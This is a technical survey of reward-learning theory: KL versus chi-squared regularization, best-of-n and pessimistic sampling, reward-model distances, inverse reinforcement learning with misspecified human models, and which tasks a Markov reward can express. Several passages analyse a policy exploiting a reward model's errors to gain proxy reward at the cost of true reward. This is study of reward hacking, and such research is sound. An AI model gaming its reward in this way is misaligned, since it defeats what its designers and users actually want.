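Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that a chi-squared penalty removes the need for the learned policy to be well covered. Write K for a policy's coverage coefficient, and suppose π̂ maximizes the proxy return minus βK. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

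regret ≤ ε₂√K* + βK* + (ε₂√K̂ − βK̂)

where K* belongs to π* and K̂ to π̂. The last bracket contains everything that depends on π̂. However large K̂ becomes, this bracket is at most ε₂²/(4β), because the penalty grows faster than the possible error. Choosing β = ε₂/(2√K*) gives

regret ≤ 2ε₂√K*

The bound also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the learned policy performs at least nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Setting β this way requires ε₂ and K*, which a designer usually doesn't know.

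A KL penalty does not guarantee that an accurate reward model will yield a good policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a safe output (true reward 0.5) half the time, a good output (reward 1) and a bad output (reward 0) with probability 0.0005 each, and a useless output (reward 0) otherwise. About 13% of datasets with 1,000 comparisons contain neither the good nor the bad output, and a reward model fitted to one of these datasets may swap their rewards.

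If it does, a KL penalty with β = 0.072 yields the bad output about half the time and loses 0.25 compared with always choosing the safe one. The best KL penalty, with β near 0.145, still loses 0.03, while the best chi-squared penalty loses 0.001. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL-penalized policy can multiply an output's probability by as much as e^(1/β), while the chi-squared penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + 1/β. Huang, Zhan and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which the KL penalty fails at every strength.

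Their algorithm, χPO, applies the idea to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the training objective, χPO replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the sum of that logarithm and the ratio itself. The constant in χPO's guarantee grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and they attribute this growth to the Bradley–Terry model.

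### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so its coverage coefficient is at most n and its average error at most ε₂√n. A small n limits the error, but the sample may then contain no good output. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that regret is at most on the order of

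K*/n + ε₂√n

ignoring logarithmic factors. If K* is 80 and ε₂ is 0.01, both terms equal 0.2 at n = 400. At n = 10,000, the second term reaches 1, the whole range of the reward.

On some problems, best-of-n provably incurs regret of this kind, and no choice of n can reduce it below the order of ε₂^(2/3). The best achievable regret is on the order of ε₂√K*, or about 0.09 in the example, and no algorithm can guarantee less than a quarter of that. Best-of-n can match the optimal dependence on ε₂ if the best policy's largest probability ratio is small, not just its average ratio.

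Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples approximately from the policy that a chi-squared penalty would produce. It draws n outputs, uses their scores to set a cutoff, and accepts an output with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Increasing n makes the approximation more accurate without weakening the penalty, so the guarantee doesn't get worse.

Huang, Block and colleagues compared the two methods on school math (GSM8K), advanced math (MATH), and math and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam. The language model Phi-3-Mini generated about 20,000 answers per question, and four reward models scored them. Each method could draw up to 8,192 of these answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, with best-of-n first and the pessimistic method second.

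| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 / 0.9 | 3.3 / 3.4 | −5.6 / −0.7 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 / 5.6 | 15.4 / 18.4 | 7.6 / 14.3 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 / 12.0 | 41.7 / 41.5 | 25.4 / 24.5 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 / 12.4 | 21.7 / 26.7 | 16.2 / 21.1 |

The pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 cases, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers tuned its penalty and left n fixed, which favors the pessimistic method. They suspect its advantage was small because answers were scored only as right or wrong. When answers are scored this way, the best policy chooses evenly among correct answers, and its largest and average probability ratios are the same, so best-of-n should already do well.

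### Accuracy and the speed of learning

A reward model can also be too flat to teach a policy quickly. If a policy has a separate parameter for each output y, the proxy's gradient for that parameter is

π(y) · (R̃(y) − J(π, R̃))

The length of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the current policy. So if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy produces, training barely changes the policy, even if the model ranks every pair correctly.

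In the three-action problem with true reward (0, 3, 1), the proxy (0, 0.02, 0.01) ranks all three pairs of actions correctly, while the proxy (1, 3, 0) ranks one pair incorrectly. Starting from the uniform policy, gradient ascent on the second proxy initially raises the true return about 120 times as fast as gradient ascent on the first. Both eventually lead to the best action.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that both proxy and true reward rise slowly when reward variance under the initial policy is low, and that a more accurate reward model can have lower variance than a less accurate one. The best reward model also depends on the policy. A model that distinguishes only among excellent answers gives nearly the same score to most answers from a policy that rarely writes excellent ones.

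These theorems concern training time, not the quality of the final policy. In the three-action example, multiplying the accurate proxy by 100 also removes most of the difference in speed, reducing the ratio from 120 to 1.2. A single scaling factor helps less when scores barely vary on some prompts and vary widely on others.

Evidence is mixed on whether a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality in practice. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several papers on a lack of correlation between reward models' reported scores and the performance of policies trained with those models. It also cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations, which concentrate on a model's failures, predict policy performance better than averages do. This fits the theory, since a policy can exploit a failure that hardly affects the average.

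*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces an accuracy benchmark whose scores correlate highly with performance in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. It uses new human-written prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. A harder test can therefore help in choosing among reward models. But a correlation across the models and training methods in one experiment doesn't bound a policy's regret under further optimization.

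### Distances that bound regret

Instead of counting ranking errors, researchers can measure the distance between two reward functions. EPIC, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced, does so without training a policy. It first converts each reward R(s, a, s′) into a standard form:

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from one chosen distribution, and A is an action drawn from another. If someone adds potential shaping to R, the added terms cancel, so rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and returns

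√((1 − ρ)/2)

This distance is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. In the three-action problem with uniform sampling, the distance from the true reward (0, 3, 1) is 0.5 for the proxy (0, 2, 3) and about 0.02 for the proxy (0, 3, 1.1). In such one-step problems, the distance equals the sine of half the projected angle.

The same paper proves that the EPIC distance between two rewards bounds the regret of policies that are optimal for one of them. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true reward predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in new environments. However, EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it can compare rewards on transitions that never occur. The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues also standardize, rescale and compare rewards, but they can take the environment's transitions into account.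 They bound the worst-case loss from above and below.

The constants in such bounds depend on coverage. In the earlier example, half of the 10,000 actions have a true reward of 1 and half have −1, and the proxy overrates one bad action. The EPIC distance under uniform sampling is only 0.015, yet maximizing the proxy loses the full range of the true reward. Any bound on this loss that multiplies the distance by the range and a constant therefore needs a constant of at least 67.

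Calculating either distance also requires the true reward. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) could report EPIC distances because its tasks had known goals. As *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, developers mostly use learned rewards when they don't know the true one. They then have to evaluate the learned reward by training a policy and asking people to judge its outputs. This is expensive, and the result depends on the training algorithm and its settings. The reward model was also trained on people's approval, so the evaluation may repeat its mistakes.

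Even a developer who judges outputs perfectly can miss the reward model's errors on rare outputs. The developer needs about 3,000 samples from the reference policy to have a 95% chance of seeing an output with probability 0.001 at least once. Finding these errors takes fewer samples from the optimized policy, which produces overrated outputs often, but the developer can sample from it only after some optimization.

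## Inferring a reward from a wrong model of human behavior

Asking people to judge a policy's outputs exposes a reward model's errors only if their judgments reflect what they want. But people act on impulse, plan badly and misjudge odds, so any method that learns a reward from human choices needs an assumption about how those choices depend on the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the general form of this problem. The learner observes a policy and infers the reward function behind it, using an assumed rule, called a behavioral model, that turns rewards into policies. A wrong reward does no harm if the goal is only to imitate a skilled driver and the reward still produces good driving, but it matters if the goal is to learn what the driver values.

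### Three behavioral models

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat three models as standard:

- An optimal person always takes an action that leads to the highest available return.
- A Boltzmann-rational person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the highest return still available after that action. The parameter β is known as the temperature, although a larger β makes behavior less random.
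- A person who follows the maximal causal entropy model maximizes return plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of their action choices at each step.

For a single choice, the last two models are the same if β = 1/α. With two options and β = 1, both reduce to the Bradley–Terry model. Over several steps they differ, because a person who maximizes entropy also avoids plans that a mistake would ruin. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveler who takes a slow direct train instead of a faster route with connections they could miss.

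Suppose the direct train leads to a state with ten possible moves, all worth 0. The faster route leads to a state where one move is worth 1 and the others are disastrous. With α and β equal to 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational traveler takes the faster route 73% of the time. A traveler who maximizes causal entropy takes the direct train 79% of the time, because having ten equally good moves adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the direct train's value.

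### What behavior leaves open when the model is right

Even under a correct behavioral model, several rewards can fit the same behavior, a problem known as partial identifiability. In the three-action problem, a person who acts optimally always takes b, whether their true reward is (0, 3, 1) or (1, 3, 0). These rewards rank a and c in opposite orders, so an observer can infer that b is best but not which of a and c the person prefers.

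Boltzmann-rational behavior reveals more about the reward, because action probabilities depend on the gaps between the actions' values. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann and causal entropy models determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution of reward among possible next states. Neither transformation changes the ranking of policies, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

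A reward that fits a person's behavior in one environment may rank policies incorrectly in another. Suppose a lever leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 100 for red and −100 for blue then fits the person's behavior as well as a reward of 0 for both. If a new lever leads to the red room 60% of the time, pulling it is worth 20 under the first reward and 0 under the second. None of the standard models of human behavior can guarantee that a learned reward will rank policies correctly after the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

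### One observation, three rewards

The behavioral model may also be wrong. Suppose a person chooses between salad and cake many times and takes the cake 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of the choice equal β times the reward gap:

β · (R(cake) − R(salad)) = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1

A learner who assumes β = 1 infers that cake is worth 1 more than salad, and one who assumes β = 2 infers 0.5. Maximizing either reward means serving cake. The size of the gap matters when the designer combines the learned reward with another term. If the designer subtracts a penalty of 0.7 for serving cake, the first learner still serves cake, but the second serves salad.

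Suppose the person values salad 1 more than cake, but the sight of cake adds 2 to its apparent value at the moment of choice. If their choices follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and these distorted values, they again take the cake 73% of the time. Either learner now wrongly infers that the person values cake more than salad. With true rewards of 1 for salad and 0 for cake, the person gets an average reward of 0.27 when choosing for themselves, but a machine that maximizes the inferred reward always serves cake, so they get 0. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because a person who really valued cake 1 more than salad would choose cake just as often.

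### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

A learner might try to infer a person's biases along with their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior can't determine both, even with a preference for simple explanations. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p is the rule, biases included, that turns the reward R into a policy. They assume the learner knows the complete policy but not p or R, so more observations of behavior wouldn't help. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy.

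Without assumptions about the planner, every reward therefore remains possible. This ambiguity could lead to high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest possible regret.

Occam's razor usually helps when many explanations fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an explanation. Given any pair that fits, a few more lines of code can run p on R to get the policy and then build one of these pairs from it:

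| Planner | Reward | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed policy | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does the worst thing |

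Each of these is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. The pair that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include such details.

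Likewise, if (p, R) fits a person's behavior, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues R from someone who pursues −R and reliably fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that one could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the shortest. Their results therefore assume a language that can express the steps above briefly. They also acknowledge that they only conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer. They support the conjecture by pointing to the variety of human biases and to disagreements, between cultures and even within one person, about what counts as rational. The result about R and −R doesn't depend on this conjecture.

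Another objection is that people routinely infer what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which they didn't learn from observation alone. The argument allows a learner to succeed with the right assumptions, and some of these may be modest. For example, a learner that assumes people get what they want more often than they would by chance can't accept both R and −R. It could still accept the second row of the table, in which the person never errs. Asking people about their values doesn't avoid the problem either, because their answers are also behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the answers can change with the order of the questions.

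A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. But when two rewards predict the same human behavior, it still matters which one a machine maximizes, as the salad and cake example shows.

### Which wrong models are harmless

A learner has to assume some model of human behavior, and no such model is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate asked in 2022 which errors are harmless. Let f be the assumed model and g the rule the person actually follows. If the person's reward is R, the learner observes the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if, for every R, every such R′ is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the learner infers a reward equivalent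 to R when f is correct.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, or that they order all policies the same way. The table lists the errors that each model tolerates.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't reveal the ordering |
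| Boltzmann | Any, as long as every action has some probability and the optimal actions are the likeliest | Only a wrong temperature |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight α |

If a person takes the better of two options 73% of the time, a learner that assumes the person is optimal can explain the mixed choices only as indifference, so it concludes that the options are equally good. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model ranks the options correctly at any temperature.

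A Boltzmann model can also identify the best option when the person isn't Boltzmann-rational. Suppose someone chooses the best of three options 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, even though the second-best is much better than the worst. The model identifies the best option but wrongly treats the other two as equally good.

The salad lover falls outside the tolerated class because they more often choose the option they value less. The traveler who maximizes causal entropy also falls outside it. This traveler is most likely to take the direct train, although the faster route has the higher return, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that the direct train has the higher return.

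Besides the temperature, a learner has to assume how strongly the person discounts the future and what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the learned reward can have different optimal policies from the true one. The only exception is that the discount factor doesn't matter where actions have no effect on the next state. The theorem covers the three standard models and any other whose behavior doesn't change under potential shaping (for the discount factor) or redistribution (for the transitions). It doesn't measure how large the resulting error is, and at the time Skalse and Abate expected small errors in these parameters to cause only small errors in the ranking.

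### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the size of the errors. The reward depends on parameters θ, and the learner chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its model of the person. The paper measures the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual policy and the assumed one.

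Their negative result applies to any environment with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any dataset, they construct a person whose policy has an arbitrarily small divergence from the model, yet the squared error in θ exceeds half of its largest possible value. This person is strongly drawn to tiny regions around exactly the actions in the dataset.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The person's θ is close to 0, so low numbers are better, but they overvalue a tiny region around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the region is a trillionth wide, they choose from it less than 0.1% of the time, and the KL divergence is below 0.01 nats. A learner who sees only the choice 1 infers that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has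 to match the data and the data need not be typical of the person.

Their positive result assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ, which means that the log-probability of each action curves downward at a rate of at least c as θ changes. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) · KL(actual policy ‖ assumed policy at the true θ)

With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ whose predicted policy has the smallest divergence from the person's actual policy. Log-concavity makes this divergence rise by at least c/2 times the squared distance from that best fit. At the true θ, the total divergence is the model's error, and the rise can't exceed it, so the squared distance between the inferred and true θ is at most 2/c times the model's error.

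The cake example fits this bound. If the reward gap lies between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2. With the true reward, the assumed model predicts that the person chooses salad 73% of the time, but the person chooses it 27% of the time, a divergence of 0.46 nats. The bound allows an error of up to 2.2 in the reward gap, and the actual error is 2. Reversing the ranking in this example requires a large error in the human model.

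Under log-concavity, an action cannot become less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that actions can violate this condition even in a three-by-three grid, where going up from the center is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They also derive bounds for particular biases. If a person's discount factor differs from the assumed one, the divergence is at most a constant times the difference, but the constant can be large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 7.3 nats.

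The experiments were more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In a lunar landing game, they misjudged the effect of the engines or hadn't finished learning to play. Hong and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The learner's model was then moved step by step from near-optimal play to this imitation. In every test, reward error shrank along with model error, and no small model error produced a large reward error. But the learner inferred only one number in each test, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so there were few other ways to explain the behavior.

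### Sensitivity by degree

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures reward error with a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards order policies the same way, 1 when they order them in reverse, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated. The paper rejects squared distance because 0.001R and −0.001R are close but order policies in reverse. A model of human behavior is robust up to ε if the learned reward is always within a STARC distance of ε from the true one.

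For the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, the tolerable errors are provably a narrow class, consisting of exactly those in which the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their own. No continuous behavioral model, including these two, guarantees a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards if the observed policy can deviate slightly from the model's prediction.

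A nearly indifferent person shows how this can happen. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.001, they take the better option 50.025% of the time. If the gap is reversed, they take that same option 49.975% of the time. Telling these rates apart would take about 16 million observed choices, and any slight bias could turn one into the other. The theorem's result is less serious here than it sounds, because choosing the wrong option loses the person only 0.001 in reward. If the learner knew that the gap was at least 0.5, the two rates would be 62% and 38%, and small errors would do no harm.

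Under the same conditions as before, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. This contradicts what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022.

The example of the room that a person can leave permanently shows why. Suppose the person values each step in the room at 0.1 and everything outside at 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying forever is worth 1 and leaving at once is worth 0.1, so with β = 1 they stay 71% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 could infer either of the rewards in the last two rows of the table.

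| Reward | Stay forever, at 0.89 | Leave at once, at 0.89 | Stay forever, at 0.9 | Leave at once, at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.1 per step in the room | 0.91 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Inferred: 0.111 per step in the room | 1.01 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Inferred: −10.9 for staying, −100 for leaving | −99.1 | −100 | −109 | −100 |

At the assumed discount factor, both inferred rewards make staying worth 0.9 more than leaving, so both fit the behavior. But the second ranks leaving above staying at the correct discount factor. It differs from the first only by potential shaping with the assumed discount factor of 0.89, which would be harmless if that factor were correct. A small error in the discount factor makes this ambiguity harmful because the potential can be arbitrarily large.

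Redistribution causes the same problem when the transition probabilities are wrong. If a lever leads to the red room 51% of the time and the learner assumes 50%, a reward of 100 in the red room and −100 in the other room adds 2 to the true value of pulling the lever, but the learner calculates that it adds 0.

These theorems describe the worst case over all reward functions, so a single bad pair makes a model fail. In the table, a learner that knew the reward depended only on the state, with 0 outside, would have to choose 0.111, which is nearly right. This also explains much of the contrast with Hong and colleagues, who assume that only one reward fits best. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in this way, but warn that the restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. They also recommend combining IRL with other sources of data and examining learned rewards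 before using them.

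## Which tasks a Markov reward can express

Anyone who infers a reward from behavior assumes that some reward function expresses what the person wants. The results on proxies rest on the same assumption about the true reward R, which is a function of the current state and action. Such a reward is called a Markov reward because it doesn't depend on earlier history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study which tasks such a reward can express.

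### Three notions of task

If a task is just one deterministic policy that the designer wants, a Markov reward can always express it, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out. It is enough to pay 1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. But a single best policy doesn't determine how the others compare. In a grid with a goal and a fire, an agent that never moves and an agent that walks into the fire both fail to reach the goal, and most designers would prefer the first failure. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three richer notions of task:

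- A set of acceptable policies divides the deterministic policies into good and bad ones.
- An ordering of policies ranks deterministic policies. It can include ties and can leave some policies uncompared.
- An ordering of trajectories ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, the agent should reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or else reach a subgoal within twenty.

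A reward expresses an ordering if the returns from the starting state fall in the same order. It can express a set of acceptable policies in either a strict or a looser sense. The strict sense requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to be worse. The looser sense requires only that every acceptable policy have a higher return from the starting state than every unacceptable one.

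Abel and colleagues prove that for each notion, there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

### A task with no Markov reward

Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, starting in room 1. On each visit it turns the room's heater on or off, which doesn't affect where it goes next. The wiring can't support both heaters, so the task is to heat exactly one room, which means taking different actions in the two states.

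Let w₁ and w₂ be the discounted shares of time the robot spends in the two rooms. With γ = 0.5, they are 2/3 and 1/3. A policy's return is the sum of what it earns in each room:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Heat room 1 only | Yes | w₁R(1, on) + w₂R(2, off) |
| Heat room 2 only | Yes | w₁R(1, off) + w₂R(2, on) |
| Heat both | No | w₁R(1, on) + w₂R(2, on) |
| Heat neither | No | w₁R(1, off) + w₂R(2, off) |

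The two acceptable policies have a combined return of

w₁[R(1, on) + R(1, off)] + w₂[R(2, on) + R(2, off)]

The two unacceptable policies have the same combined return as the two acceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. No Markov reward therefore expresses the task, even by the looser standard. The same argument rules out the corresponding ordering of policies and, with weights 1 and γ in place of w₁ and w₂, an ordering of two-step trajectories.

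Abel and colleagues add that no choice of transitions or discount factor would help in an environment with two states and two actions. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, which says that if a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every starting state. Suppose heating only room 1 is optimal. If heating only room 2 isn't optimal, then some single change to it gives a policy that does at least as well, and every such change gives an unacceptable policy. If heating only room 2 is also optimal, then both actions are optimal in both rooms, and all four policies tie.

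A designer who needs only one acceptable policy can still use a Markov reward to make that policy optimal. A reward of 1 for heating room 1 and −1 for heating room 2 makes heating only room 1 the best policy, with a return of 2/3. But this reward wrongly ranks heating both rooms (1/3) and heating neither (0) above heating only room 2 (−1/3). Skalse and Abate consider such errors important because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so a reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

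If the task is only to avoid heating both rooms, a reward can satisfy the looser standard for acceptable policies but not the strict one. A penalty of 1 for each use of a heater satisfies the looser standard, with returns of 0 for heating neither room, −1/3 for room 2 only, −2/3 for room 1 only and −1 for both. The strict standard would require the three acceptable policies to have equal returns. Because the returns for neither and both have the same sum as the returns for room 1 only and room 2 only, heating both rooms would then have that same return.

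### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that decide whether a task is expressible in a known environment and, if it is, construct a reward. They rely on return being linear in the reward once the policy's occupancy measure is known. Each demand of the task then becomes a linear inequality with the reward values as unknowns, such as

J(π, R) ≥ J(π′, R) + ε

for a policy π that should beat π′. A linear program, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, finds the reward with the largest margin ε. If the margin is positive, the reward expresses the task, and otherwise no Markov reward does. In the heater task, adding the inequalities for two separate pairs of policies gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the margin can't be positive.

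Comparing each acceptable policy with every unacceptable one would take too long, since even ten states with four actions each give about a million policies. It is enough to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbors, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. In this example, each acceptable policy has at most 30 neighbors. If the acceptable policies are better than all of these neighbors, the optimal policy must be acceptable. Any unacceptable policy can then be improved one state at a time until it becomes optimal, and it must pass through a neighbor on the way. Since that neighbor is at least as good as the original policy and worse than every acceptable one, the original policy is also worse than every acceptable one.

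These algorithms run in polynomial time in the size of the environment and the task description, but an ordering of all policies can be enormously long. They also require that rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard when the designer allows only a few values, such as 0 and 1, so probably no algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The same method can search for one reward that works in several environments if their inequalities are combined. Such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has a reward that expresses the task. Suppose the designer considers heating only room 1 and heating only room 2 equally good, and both better than heating neither. When the robot alternates between rooms, the bonus for heating room 2 must be twice the bonus for room 1, because the discounted time in room 2 is half as long. If the robot moves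 to a random room at each step, room 1 gets 3/4 of the discounted time and room 2 gets 1/4, so the bonus for room 2 must be three times as large, and no single reward can satisfy both conditions.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. Clearly more sets were expressible under the looser standard than under the strict one, and fewer were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. These results don't show how often real tasks are inexpressible, because the sets were random and a designer's acceptable policies would usually have something in common.

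In another experiment, an agent learned to cross a grid that contained fire, where its moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. Near the fire, the two acceptable policies moved in a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. With a reward constructed by the algorithm, the agent quickly learned one of them. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behavior. The constructed reward had an advantage because the algorithm built it from the acceptable policies.

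### Policies that differ only where the agent never goes

Abel and colleagues give a second example of an inexpressible task, in which the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the starting state and action 1 in another state. After action 2, the agent never reaches the other state. A policy that takes action 2 in both states therefore behaves identically and has the same return under any reward function.

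Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object that such a task isn't a reasonable goal. They define goals as preferences over what happens, so two policies that produce the same distribution of histories must be equally good. On this view, the example shows a flaw in defining tasks by policies rather than a limit on what rewards can express.

The objection doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof for all three notions of task uses the example of acting differently in two states, where all four policies produce different histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude that task because it violates an axiom about how preferences carry over when the same step comes before two different futures. The algorithms are also unaffected, since they work for any list of policies. The objection does make the experimental shares harder to interpret. In environments where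 some policies never visit a state, a random task may be inexpressible only because it distinguishes between policies that behave identically.

### Adding history to the state

The heater task becomes expressible if the reward can depend on what the robot did in the previous room. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot's action differs from its previous one, and 0 at the first step. With γ = 0.5, both acceptable policies have a return of 0.5 and both unacceptable ones a return of 0. To make this a Markov reward, the state has to record the previous action as well as the room, which raises the number of states from two to five.

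The theory of proxies then applies to the larger set of states. But a proxy that depends only on the room and the current action can't be equivalent to the true reward, because it would have to express the original task, which no reward of that form can do.

History works much more generally. If a designer ranks policies by the expected value of some utility u of the whole history, Bowling and colleagues note that the reward for each step can be the change in utility that the step causes:

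r = u(history including this step) − u(history before it)

Without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the final history, apart from a constant. But computing the reward requires remembering the history, which an observer with limited memory might not be able to do. With ten states and four actions, there can be about 10¹⁶ histories of ten steps. An agent that treated each one as a separate state would hardly ever encounter the same state twice, so it could learn little from experience.

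A designer can avoid most of this difficulty by recording only the history that matters to the task, such as the last action, but must know in advance what matters. Recording history can't help if the goal isn't an expected value over histories.

### Several rewards with minimum levels

Another remedy is to use several Markov rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy acceptable if its return under each reward reaches a set minimum. Miura solves the task of acting differently in two states with two rewards, one that pays 1 for one of the actions and another that pays −1 for it. In the heater example with γ = 0.9, and without normalizing returns, the discounted amount of heating is as follows:

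| Policy | Discounted heating |
|---|---|
| Neither room | 0 |
| Room 2 only | 4.7 |
| Room 1 only | 5.3 |
| Both rooms | 10 |

Requiring at least 2 from the positive reward and at least −8 from the negative one limits the amount to between 2 and 8, and only the acceptable policies fall in that range.

Miura also gives exact conditions in terms of occupancy measures. Each minimum allows only the occupancies on one side of a plane. Several rewards can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy's occupancy is a weighted average of the acceptable ones'. One reward with one minimum is enough if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable occupancies equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. In the heater task, the four occupancies are the corners of a rectangle, with the acceptable policies at opposite corners. One reward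 isn't enough because the diagonals cross, and the crossing point is an average of both the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair.

Deterministic policies lie at corners of the polytope, and no corner is an average of other points. Several rewards together can therefore express any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same occupancy as an unacceptable one. This condition excludes the example with the unreached state.

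The result is weaker if the agent can act at random. A robot that flips a coin at each visit has a discounted heating total of 5, so it passes both tests, although it often does the same thing in consecutive rooms. Changing the minimums or adding rewards wouldn't exclude it, because its occupancy is the average of those of the two acceptable policies, and any policy whose occupancy is an average of acceptable ones reaches every minimum that they do. There can also be as many rewards as unacceptable policies, and the rewards don't rank the acceptable policies.

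### Trade-offs, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate study three common types of task and require a reward to order all policies correctly, including those that act at random.

In multi-objective tasks, the designer has several reward functions and a rule for combining their returns into one ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express this ordering only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. This is because return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a combined return that depends only on the individual returns must be a linear function of them.

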